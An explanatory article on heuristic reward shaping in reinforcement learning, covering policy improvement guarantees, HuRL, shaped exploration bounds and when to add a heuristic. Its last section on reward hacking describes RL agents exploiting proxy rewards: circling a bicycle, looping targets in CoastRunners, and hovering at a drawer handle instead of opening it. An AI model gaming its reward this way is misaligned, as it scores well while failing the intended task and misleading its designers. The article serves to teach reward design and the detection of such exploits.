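# Heuristic rewards in reinforcement learning and guarantees of beating a baseline policy

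## Task reward, heuristic reward and baseline policy

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The task reward, which defines success, is often rare. A robot arm that earns 1 for opening a cabinet and 0 for everything else may make thousands of attempts without earning anything, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Practitioners therefore add a heuristic reward, a hand-written score for behaviour that looks like progress, such as moving the hand toward the handle. This often speeds up learning, but it can also lead the arm away from the task, because behaviour that earns more heuristic reward doesn't always open more cabinets. In response, researchers have developed guarantees, some about the best possible behaviour under the altered reward and others about whether the learned behaviour beats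 an existing one, called the baseline policy.

### The cabinet task

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the arm is in a state sₜ (its joint angles, the position of its hand, how far out the drawer is), takes an action aₜ (a motor command), and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in each state. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) includes this bound among its definitions.

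The cabinet is a real benchmark task in simulation, FrankaCabinet, which Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, used to study heuristic rewards. Their reward code pays a task reward of 1 once the drawer has slid past 0.39 on the simulator's scale. The heuristic reward has many terms, and two of them are enough for a running example:

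h(s, a) = (1/(1 + d²))² − c·‖a‖²

Here d is the distance from the hand to the handle, so the first term is 0.25 at distance 1, 0.64 at distance 0.5, and close to 1 at the handle. The second term penalises large movements. In it, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands, and c is a weight the designer picks. To simplify further, we assume the episode ends when the drawer opens.

Each reward has its own return. The task return J(π) and the heuristic return H(π) are

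J(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

H(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where E_π is the average over all the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that π might produce. The task-only policy π_J is what comes out of training on r alone, and the heuristic policy π_H is what comes out of training on h alone. Both symbols stand for *trained* policies, with all the flaws of a finite training run. If π_J were the true optimum for the task, no policy could beat it, and J(π_H) > J(π_J) would be impossible. Yet that inequality is what designers hope for when they write a heuristic, and Lee and colleagues take it as the mark of a good one.

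J and H can rank policies differently. Suppose two policies both bring the hand to the handle at step 20. The opener then pulls, and the drawer opens at step 50, for a task return of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The hoverer rests its hand on the handle forever, for a task return of 0. But from step 20 on, the hoverer collects a heuristic return of about 82, while the opener collects at most 22 because success ends the episode. Training on h alone would favour hovering. Training on the mixture J(π) + λH(π), where λ is the weight on the heuristic reward, favours opening only if λ is below about 0.01, and the penalty for pulling lowers this threshold somewhat. The benchmark's full reward reduces the incentive to hover by adding terms that reward the drawer's movement.

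A baseline policy is the policy that the learned one must match or beat on J. It could be a controller already in service, π_J, or π_H, as in the constraint J(π) ≥ J(π_H) that Lee and colleagues impose during training. A guarantee of beating the baseline means little if the baseline is weak. If π_H is the hoverer, for example, every policy already satisfies the constraint.

### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

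The return scores a whole policy. Learning also needs a score for single decisions. The value function V_π(s) is the return that π can expect from state s onward. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the arm takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

Suppose the gripper holds the handle and the arm has one decision left. A straight pull opens the drawer with probability 0.8, and a twist with probability 0.2. If π chooses each action with probability 0.5, then V_π = 0.5, so the pull has advantage +0.3 and the twist −0.3. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by π's probabilities. They also depend on the reward, so a slow drift toward the handle can have a positive advantage for h and zero advantage for r.

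In most current work a neural network with adjustable parameters θ computes the policy, and training changes θ so that the return goes up. Policy gradient methods estimate the direction of steepest ascent from a batch of experience:

ĝ = average over the batch of ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ

The factor ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and Âₜ is an estimate of the action's advantage. The update makes actions that did better than average more likely and the rest less likely. In the pull and twist example, suppose the probability of pulling is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with a single parameter θ that starts at 0. Both actions then have probability 0.5, and their advantages are 0.3 for the pull and −0.3 for the twist. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.5 for the pull and −0.5 for the twist, so the expected gradient is 0.5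 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.3) = 0.15. A step of size 1 moves θ to 0.15, which raises the probability of pulling to 0.537 and the task return from 0.5 to about 0.522.

Large steps are risky because the advantages describe the old policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits these steps with little computation. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes over the same batch. The usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the one-step errors r + γV(s′) − V(s) along the trajectory, where s′ is the next state, and shrinks each later error by a further factor γκ, with κ between 0 and 1. During the passes, PPO tracks the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of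 min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where Â is the estimated advantage. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive estimated advantage gains nothing more from this objective once its probability has risen by a fifth, so the probability of the pull would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6 and then stay there until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit. However, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, the clipped objective in the form that many implementations use is not in general a lower bound on performance, so a PPO update can still make the policy worse.

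### The performance difference lemma

Any claim that one policy beats another needs a way to compare their returns. The standard tool is an exact identity that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[ Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ]

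The formula scores each action the new policy takes by the old policy's advantage, then adds up the scores with discounting. It needs γ < 1 and bounded rewards (or a task of fixed length).

The proof uses the fact that, on average, A_π(sₜ, aₜ) equals r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ). When we multiply this by γᵗ and sum over a trajectory of π′, the γᵗ⁺¹V_π(sₜ₊₁) from each step cancels the −γᵗ⁺¹V_π(sₜ₊₁) from the next. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards, which averages to J(π′), and −V_π(s₀), which averages to −J(π).

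We can check the lemma on the pull-and-twist decision. If π′ pulls 90% of the time, then J(π′) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 0.24 more than π's 0.5. The lemma gives the same gain, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.24.

Once the task has two steps instead of one, a good deal depends on which states the arm visits. Suppose the hand can approach the handle from the left or the right, and π always goes left, where the drawer opens half the time whatever the arm does next. On the right, π would pull gently, which also works half the time, but a hard pull jams the drawer. If π′ goes right and pulls hard, its return without discounting is 0, compared with 0.5 for π. The lemma gives the same difference of −0.5, since going right has advantage 0 and the hard pull has advantage −0.5. But π never visits the right side, so an estimate that averages over the states in π's own data, as practical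 algorithms do, is zero and implies no change in return.

The weights in the lemma come from the new policy's occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and action. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes the lemma as 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage over the normalised occupancy measure. At γ = 0.99, an average advantage of 0.001 therefore amounts to a difference of 0.1 in return. Lee and colleagues write the lemma as an expected advantage, without the discounted sum or the factor, so a reader has to restore the factor to calculate the size of an improvement.

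If the new policy's average advantage over the old one is zero or more in *every* state, the sum can't be negative whatever the occupancy measure, so the new policy is at least as good. Schulman and colleagues use this to derive the classic result that exact policy iteration, which picks the action with the highest advantage in each state, never makes a policy worse. They also note that when the advantages are estimated, the average will typically be negative in some states, and then the argument fails.

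### Three promises

Papers on heuristic rewards make three kinds of promise, and it is easy to take one for another.

An added reward is policy-invariant if the set of optimal policies is the same with it as without it. The best-known way to get this property is potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a score assigned to each state. Policy invariance does not guarantee that training will find an optimal policy.

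A policy improvement guarantee means that the new policy performs at least as well as a particular baseline, J(π_new) ≥ J(π_baseline), even if neither is close to optimal. An arm that opens the drawer 11% of the time improves on one that manages 10%, though both may be far from the best possible. Proofs of improvement often assume that the algorithm knows the advantages exactly. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that each round of policy iteration improves the policy when a table holds a separate value for every state, but when a neural network or other approximation replaces the table, errors in the values can corrupt the updates, even with infinite data.

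Certified improvement, which the literature calls safe policy improvement, requires a method to use a finite sample to return a policy that beats the baseline, up to a stated margin, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted probability of error. This probability is over the random draw of the sample. If the baseline opens the drawer in 60 of 100 test attempts and the new policy in 66 of 100, the gap is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 0.007, and the improvement is hardly in doubt.

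A benchmark statistic with a similar name, "probability of improvement", adds to the confusion. Lee and colleagues report a value of 62% for their method over the heuristic policy. This estimates how often a training run of their method outscores a run on the heuristic alone, averaged over 29 benchmark tasks. It doesn't bound the chance that a particular trained policy will be worse than its baseline on a new task.

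As Lee and colleagues put it, policy invariance "does not imply policy improvement", and a one-step example shows this. A gripper holds a drawer handle, and the arm either pushes or pulls. Pushing never opens the drawer, and pulling opens it with probability 0.8. Adding 0.5 to the reward for both actions makes the expected reward 1.3 for pulling and 0.5 for pushing, so the best policy is still to pull every time, and invariance holds. (In a one-step task, potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the reward for every action.) If training starts from a policy that pulls with probability 0.001 and lasts 100 attempts, the probability that the policy never pulls is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. In that case every attempt earns exactly 0.5, so every estimated advantage is zero and the policy gradient is zero. Training leaves the policy unchanged, with a task return of 0.0008, while a baseline that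 pushes or pulls with equal probability has a task return of 0.4.

More practice would have helped the arm. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of never pulling is below 1 in 10,000, so training would almost certainly have a success to learn from. But the invariance guarantee doesn't take the number of attempts into account, and realistic tasks can require more attempts than is feasible. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, potential-based shaping did no better than training on the task reward alone. They conclude that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice", but this is an overstatement, because a training run that stops short of the optimum doesn't contradict a theorem about the optimum. They also used the benchmark's heuristic reward directly as the score on states, which its designers hadn't intended, so the result may owe as much to that choice of score as to shaping itself.

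## Deciding whether to add a heuristic reward: how it speeds up learning

Suppose the arm must make 20 right moves in a row to earn a task reward of 1. At each step it chooses between a right move and a wrong one, and a wrong move ends the episode with no reward. A policy that picks at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Until the first success, the sampled policy gradient is 0, as it was for the arm that never pulled. A value network with random starting weights adds noise, but no information about the task. The expected gradient is not quite 0. If a single parameter θ controls the first move, as in the pull-and-twist example, it is about 0.0000005 without discounting.

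If we add a heuristic reward of 1/20 for each right move, half of all episodes earn something. A right first move is worth about 0.1, made up of 1/20 for the move itself and an average of 1/20 for later moves, while a wrong one is worth 0. The advantages are therefore +0.05 and −0.05, and the expected gradient for θ is 0.025, about 50,000 times larger than without the heuristic. The arm learns the later moves after the earlier ones, because a random policy reaches the tenth move only once in 512 episodes. Once the arm makes each of the first nine moves correctly with probability 0.95, it reaches the tenth in 63% of episodes.

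The same problem arises in language models when the task reward is a check on the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The training method learned by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem, so it learned nothing when every attempt in the group failed. *Tev* (2026), which deals with long tasks for language-model agents, reports a batch of 192 attempts in 24 groups that all scored 0, and its fix is a reward for partial progress. In the chain, only about one in 131,000 groups of eight random attempts contains a success. With a reward for progress, a group gives a gradient unless all eight attempts stop at the same move, which happens in only 0.4% of groups.

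### A shorter delay before informative reward

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, trace the speed-up to the reward horizon, which is how many steps ahead a learner must look to tell which action is best. More exactly, if the task is cut off after that many steps from any state the optimal policy visits, solving the shortened task must give the best first action, except with a small permitted probability of error. The noise in the returns must also stay within a fixed multiple of the gap between the best policy and the other policies. The chain has a reward horizon of 20 with the task reward alone and 1 with the heuristic.

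Their algorithm takes one state at a time, tries every course of action within the horizon often enough to compare the averages, and fixes the best first action. On the chain, there are 2²⁰ courses of action to compare at a horizon of 20, 32 at a horizon of 5, and 2 at a horizon of 1. The learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon. It also depends on the size of the critical region, the set of states that the optimal policy visits, but not on the total number of states.

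Delay also adds noise, because other rewards arrive in the meantime. Picking the better of two policies with 95% confidence takes about 2.7 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(μ₁ − μ₂)² trials of each, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each policy's return. With a gap of 0.1 between the means and standard deviations of 1, each policy needs about 541 trials. If the delay triples the standard deviations, each needs about 4,870.

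Laud and DeJong tested the effect of delay on a simulated two-legged walker that learned by Q-learning, which estimates action values and mostly takes the action with the highest one. The heuristic reward arrived after every action, or as an average after every 5 or every 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, compared with 7,000 without the heuristic. All three versions used the same scores, so most of the difference between them must come from the delay. The number of episodes grew far more slowly than exponentially with the delay, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much an ordinary learner would gain.

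Frequent reward isn't enough by itself to speed up learning. The constant 0.5 in the earlier push-or-pull example arrived after every action but carried no information. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that making the reward denser could lower the success rate, and that the distance between completing a subtask and collecting its reward had a large effect on the learned policy.

### Fewer states worth exploring

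A heuristic can also keep a learner from searching places where the goal can't be. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for a learner that keeps a table of every state and action. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. In an episode of L steps, the bonus is roughly L/√N, where N is how many times the learner has tried that action in that state. The bonus makes untested actions look good, so the learner tries them, including many that don't lead to the goal.

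Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, takes a heuristic value h(s), a guess at the best task return available from state s. The cabinet task's heuristic reward h(s, a) scored single actions instead. UCBVI-Shaped scales the bonus down to roughly βh/√N, where β ≥ 1 allows for error in the guess, and caps the estimated value of each state at βh(s). The analysis assumes that the true optimal value V*(s) never exceeds βh(s), that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that no state can occur at two different steps of an episode. The algorithm also requires a known reward function.

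For example, an agent in the middle of a corridor can go left, which is worth 0.8, or right, where the heuristic value is 0.3. With β = 1.5, nothing on the right can be worth more than 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. After some tries, the agent's estimate for going right drops below 0.8, so it stops going there and doesn't have to explore the states beyond. With β = 3, the cap would be 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the agent couldn't rule out going right.

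The result concerns the total regret, which is the sum, over n episodes, of how far each policy falls short of the optimal return. With high probability it is at most of the order of

L·β·h_max·√(S_left·A·n·log factor) + a term that grows only logarithmically with n

Here h_max is the largest heuristic value, A is the number of actions, and S_left is the number of states that the heuristic can't rule out. The comparable bound without a heuristic has L² in place of L·β·h_max and counts all the states. In the leading term, the average regret per episode falls as √(S_left/n), so ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret.

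The factor β·h_max can shrink the leading term even when the heuristic contains no hint about where to go. If an episode has 20 steps but its total reward can't exceed 1, then setting h(s) = 1 everywhere with β = 1 satisfies the assumption and shrinks the leading term by a factor of 20, just from knowing the scale of the rewards. Hints about where to go help through S_left. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues measured a large gain in small mazes when the agent started between two corridors with the goal down one of them, and a much smaller gain in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out.

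They made their heuristic values by distorting the true optimal values with random factors, which a designer facing a new task couldn't do. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) addresses this problem by studying how to learn the shaping function rather than assuming an accurate one is available.

### A shorter planning horizon

Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning (HuRL), which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses a heuristic value to change how far ahead the learner plans. It replaces the reward and the discount factor with

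r̃ = r + (1 − m)γh(s′)

γ̃ = mγ

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′), accounts for all reward after the current step. HuRL replaces a fraction 1 − m of this value with the heuristic's estimate, γh(s′), and the learner estimates the rest. The task is unchanged at m = 1, but at m = 0 it becomes a one-step problem in which the learner only has to find the action with the highest r + γh(s′).

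In each training round, the policy acts in the real task, in episodes whose length is set by the original discount γ. HuRL then modifies the reward of each recorded step, and the base algorithm, which can be any standard one, trains on the result with discount mγ. The coefficient m changes between rounds according to m_n = m₀ + (1 − m₀)·c·tanh(ω(n − 1)), where n is now the round number, ω sets the speed and c is a normalising constant. It rises from m₀ and levels off toward 1, so the heuristic's influence gradually fades.

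With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps. Setting m = 0.9 lowers the discount to 0.891 and the horizon to 1/0.109, or about 9 steps. The weight of a reward 50 steps away falls from 0.61 to 0.003, so that reward barely affects learning unless h guides the learner toward it. According to Cheng and colleagues, the amount of data needed for learning grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon. If it grows exactly with the square, the shorter horizon cuts the data needed by a factor of about 119.

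The price is that the learner solves a different task. Write V* and V_π for the optimal value and the value of policy π in the original task, and W* and W_π for the same quantities in the reshaped one. Cheng and colleagues prove that the shortfall of any policy from the optimal task return equals regret plus bias, where

regret = m·E₀[W* − W_π] + ((1 − m)/(1 − γ))·E_d[W* − W_π]

bias = E₀[V* − W*] + (γ(1 − m)/(1 − γ))·E_d[h(s′) − W*(s′)]

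E₀ averages over starting states, and E_d averages over the normalised occupancy measure of π in the original task. The regret is the part due to imperfect learning and is zero if π is optimal for the reshaped task. The bias is the part due to reshaping the task and is zero at m = 1. Lowering m makes the regret easier to reduce but makes learning rely more on the heuristic.

The second term of the regret has a weight of 10 in the numerical example, so the base algorithm must perform well in every state the policy visits, not just the starting state. At m = 0, a learner that maximised only the reshaped return from the start would learn only the first move.

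### What makes a heuristic value good or harmful

Suppose the hand is on the handle of the closed cabinet drawer. One pull opens the drawer halfway, and a second opens it fully and earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the true values of the closed and half-open states are 0.99 and 1. Suppose also that the designer's heuristic scores closeness to the handle, with h = 1 for the closed drawer and h = 0.6 for the half-open drawer, where the handle has started to slide away from the hand. At m = 0.5, holding the handle forever has a reshaped return of 0.98 and pulling twice has 0.79, so the best policy for the reshaped task is to hold the handle and never pull. Pulling twice is better only when m exceeds about 0.86.

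Now suppose the scores are 0.2 for the closed drawer and 0.4 for the half-open one. Both are far too low, and this heuristic is further from the true values overall than the closeness score is. But pulling comes out ahead at every m, because the scores put the states in the right order. Adding the same constant to h in every state changes neither the regret nor the bias.

Cheng and colleagues show the same thing with a ten-state example, in which a small reward lies close by in one direction and better ones lie behind a penalty in the other. Using the value function of a short-sighted policy as h led the learner the wrong way at m = 0.5. The value function of a purely random policy led it to the optimum because its values happen to rise in the right direction, even though the random policy has a lower return from the starting state.

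The general bound on the bias is much less encouraging. If adding some constant to h brings it within ε of V* in every state, the bias is at most ((1 − mγ)/(1 − γ))²·ε. At γ = 0.99 and m = 0.9 this is about 119ε, and 119 is also the factor by which the shorter horizon might reduce the data needed. For a task whose only reward is a single 1, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.0084.

A better bound on the bias holds for heuristics that Cheng and colleagues call improvable, meaning that in each state some action makes r + γh(s′), on average, at least as large as h(s). The low scores meet this condition, but the closeness score doesn't, because it gives the closed drawer 1 and the best next step is worth only 0.99. Only underestimates along the optimal policy's path can add to this better bound, which is 0.06 for the low scores at m = 0.9.

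Designers can use the value function of any existing policy as a heuristic, or the cautious estimates that some algorithms compute from logged data, because both are improvable. But an improvable heuristic isn't necessarily good. The short-sighted policy's value function is improvable, yet it undervalues the states on the better route.

Raising m to 1 is supposed to remove any remaining bias, but in practice the schedule may not reach 1. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best settings that Cheng and colleagues found kept m close to 0.95 throughout, and fixed values above 0.98 did worse. This is good evidence that the shorter horizon itself helped. But the best runs never returned to the original task, so their bias was not guaranteed to vanish.

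*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to learning from a fixed dataset. Its method, HUBL, changes the rewards and discounts in the data once, then runs an existing algorithm on the modified data. The heuristic value of a state is the return that followed it in the logged trajectory. The blending factor measures trust in the heuristic, so it corresponds to 1 − m. Two of the three designs for this factor make it larger for trajectories with higher returns. The analysis of HuRL doesn't apply here because it relies on collecting new data with the learned policy. Geng and colleagues instead prove a separate bound for small tabular problems, with the same trade-off between bias and regret. HUBL improved performance by 9% on average across four algorithms and 27 datasets.

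### What the proofs cover for policy gradients

A learner with a table could solve the 20-move chain without a heuristic by remembering which moves ended an episode and never repeating them. It would make at most 20 mistakes and succeed by the 21st episode. The figure of 1,048,576 comes from random exploration, and policy gradient methods such as PPO also explore randomly, by sampling actions from their own policy. So the theorems of Laud and DeJong and of Gupta and colleagues, which concern tables and systematic exploration, don't predict how much a heuristic will help PPO. HuRL's split into regret and bias holds however the policy was trained, but how fast the regret falls depends on the base algorithm.

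*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy gradient on a task much like the chain. With a reward only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate is proportional to the number of attempts in the batch times the probability of success. That probability falls exponentially with the number of steps, so the batch must grow exponentially to give a useful update. With a reward for each correct step, the batch only has to grow linearly. For the chain, ignoring constants, this reduces the batch from a million attempts to 20.

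The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters in addition to a shared block, and that the policy doesn't forget earlier steps while it learns later ones. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for neural networks. The per-step reward is also perfect, since it is given only while every step so far is correct. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a flawed heuristic like closeness to the handle.

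Other recent convergence results leave the same gap:

- Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the learner's current value estimates as the shaping scores. Training on Atari games became faster, but their convergence proofs are for tables only.
- *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) claims that a policy gradient's error falls as C/√N after N updates, and that shaping lowers C without changing the exponent. Halving C would cut the number of updates by a factor of four. But the theorem assumes that the network can represent the required functions exactly, and the lower C rests on an argument that the shaping signal is less noisy than a rare task reward.
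- *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for a policy gradient with a learned shaped reward. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't directly apply to neural networks.

A proof of convergence doesn't show that a heuristic helps, since the method might converge just as well without it. A badly chosen shaping score can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the optimal policies stay the same (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026). In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of methods whose shaping changes during training, and calls the relationship between the speed of those changes and the stability of learning unresolved. Practitioners most often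 combine a neural network, a policy gradient and an imperfect heuristic, and the evidence that the heuristic speeds up learning in this setting is still mostly experimental.

### Signs that a task needs no heuristic

The clearest sign is that the current policy already succeeds occasionally. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved, and all four failed. Two of them rewarded individual steps, using estimates made by letting the model continue from intermediate points. Those continuations never succeeded either, so the estimates contained nothing to learn from. All the methods solved a version of the task on which the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of containing at least one success.

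It is therefore worth running the current policy about 1,000 times before writing any heuristic. If it never succeeds, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%, and a heuristic should add knowledge that the policy's own attempts can't supply. If it succeeds a few dozen times, the task reward alone may well be enough. A flat reward at the start of training is weak evidence that the policy can't succeed, because at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, batches of 192 attempts would take about five rounds on average to produce the first success.

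The reasons for the speed-up also suggest when a heuristic reward will help less. If the task reward already arrives soon after the actions that earn it, the heuristic has little delay to remove. If most routes lead to the goal, it has few routes to rule out. If the states fit in a table, systematic exploration may be enough. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when one fixed distribution of data can cover the states that every policy visits, learning from the final outcome needs at most about L times as much data as learning from a reward at each of L steps. It also constructs a setting where the gap is exponential, so the benefit of per-step rewards depends on the task.

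Training on problems of varied difficulty can sometimes replace a heuristic too. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, study policy gradient training of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a reward only for the final answer. For problems beyond a critical length, the gradient is exponentially small at the start of training. But if the problems range smoothly from short to long, the model learns to solve the short ones first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable.

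The experiments of Motwani and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They trained a language model on chains of one to five school maths problems, with a reward only for the final answer. Before training, it solved 3.57% of the five-problem chains. Training on a mix of all lengths lowered this to 0%, and training only on the longest chains lowered it to 1.49%. Starting with single problems and adding one at a time raised it to 9.82%. The results may differ from those of Huang and colleagues because Huang and colleagues assume the model has already mastered each single step. Motwani and colleagues' model solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of two-problem chains, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent, so it still had to learn how to carry results forward.

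When designers can control the difficulty, raising it in stages may be safer than mixing all the levels, and it avoids the risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour. In the cabinet task, they could start with the drawer almost open and close it a little further each time the arm can open it reliably.

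## Checking the heuristic for ways to exploit it

When a task needs a heuristic, the designer should look for ways to earn the heuristic reward without doing the task. This problem is called reward hacking, where an agent scores highly on the reward it optimises while doing worse at what was intended. The designer can find many of these flaws with simple arithmetic before training starts.

### How an added reward misleads

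An agent can collect some heuristic rewards repeatedly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the agent rode in small circles and never arrived. Riding toward the goal earned a reward, and riding away carried no penalty. Suppose a circle takes 20 steps and the agent earns 0.1 on each of the 10 steps that bring it closer. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 5.3. Riding straight to a goal 30 steps away, with 0.1 for each step and 1 for arriving, is worth only 3.3. A quick check is to add up the heuristic reward around any loop that ends in the state where it began. If the total is positive, the agent gains by repeating the loop.

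OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them, often catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored 20% higher on average than human players without having to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

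An agent can also collect novelty bonuses repeatedly. These bonuses should fade as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, but Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which the agent kept watching a screen of flashing random images, which it could never learn to predict.

A bonus can also discourage finishing the task, as the hoverer in the cabinet task showed. Suppose the designer pays 0.1 for every step the hand spends near the handle, and opening the drawer earns 1 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so a policy that never opens the drawer beats one that opens it at once. A time limit doesn't solve this, because 11 steps of hovering are already worth more than the task reward. If the arm can keep track of time, its best policy is to hover until just before the limit and then open the drawer.

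The designer could instead give the 0.1 bonus only once, when the hand first reaches the handle, which removes the reason to wait. A repeated bonus that ruins the task at one discount factor can also be harmless at another. At γ = 0.9, hovering and opening are both worth 1, but at γ = 0.8, hovering is worth only 0.5.

Whether a bonus helps or harms can depend on its size. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. On the 5×5 version, PPO succeeded in 99.8% of episodes without a bonus. With a novelty bonus, it succeeded in 100% at a weight of 0.01, but only 15% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. The usual remedy is to lower the weight until the bad behaviour stops. Forbes and colleagues point out that this may also remove the bonus's benefit, and that it doesn't in general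 preserve the optimal policies.

A wrong sign may be a bug, such as a movement penalty entered as a bonus, which rewards the arm for thrashing. But a penalty with the intended sign can also make failing better than succeeding if failure ends the episode. Suppose each step has a penalty of 0.1, to encourage speed, and the drawer takes 50 steps to open. Opening it then has a return of about −3.3. If a collision also ends the episode, crashing on the first step has a return of −0.1, so the best policy is to crash immediately.

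Some heuristics do harm even though the task return rises throughout training. Suppose the task reward for a running robot is its speed in metres per second, and the designer adds a bonus for moving like a human. If a human gait reaches 3 m/s and some other gait reaches 5 m/s, any bonus above 2 per step makes the slower gait the best policy. The designer sees the speed climb to 3 m/s and has no reason to suspect the bonus. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a surprising gait in the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, a cartwheel that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A bonus for staying upright would probably have ruled out the cartwheel, which would hurt a designer who wants speed but help one who wants the robot to run.

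### Why no check can cover every policy

Ideally, a designer could prove that a heuristic can't be exploited at all. Skalse and colleagues show that this is almost never possible. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. Switching from one policy to the other then raises one return and lowers the other. For our purposes, J₁ is the task return J and J₂ is the training return J + λH.

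Their main theorem covers any set that contains some policy and all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from that policy's. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. It makes no other assumption about how the environment behaves. The theorem applies to the set of all policies and also to the set of those within a fixed margin of the optimum, so excluding bad policies doesn't relax the condition.

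The theorem holds because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights. Small changes to a policy can shift these weights in many directions. Unless the returns under the two reward functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small policy change raises one and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. Suppose a proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. The two rewards are unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room, but not if it can also clean rooms with some probability. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time has a proxy return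 of 0.4 and a true return of 1.4, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

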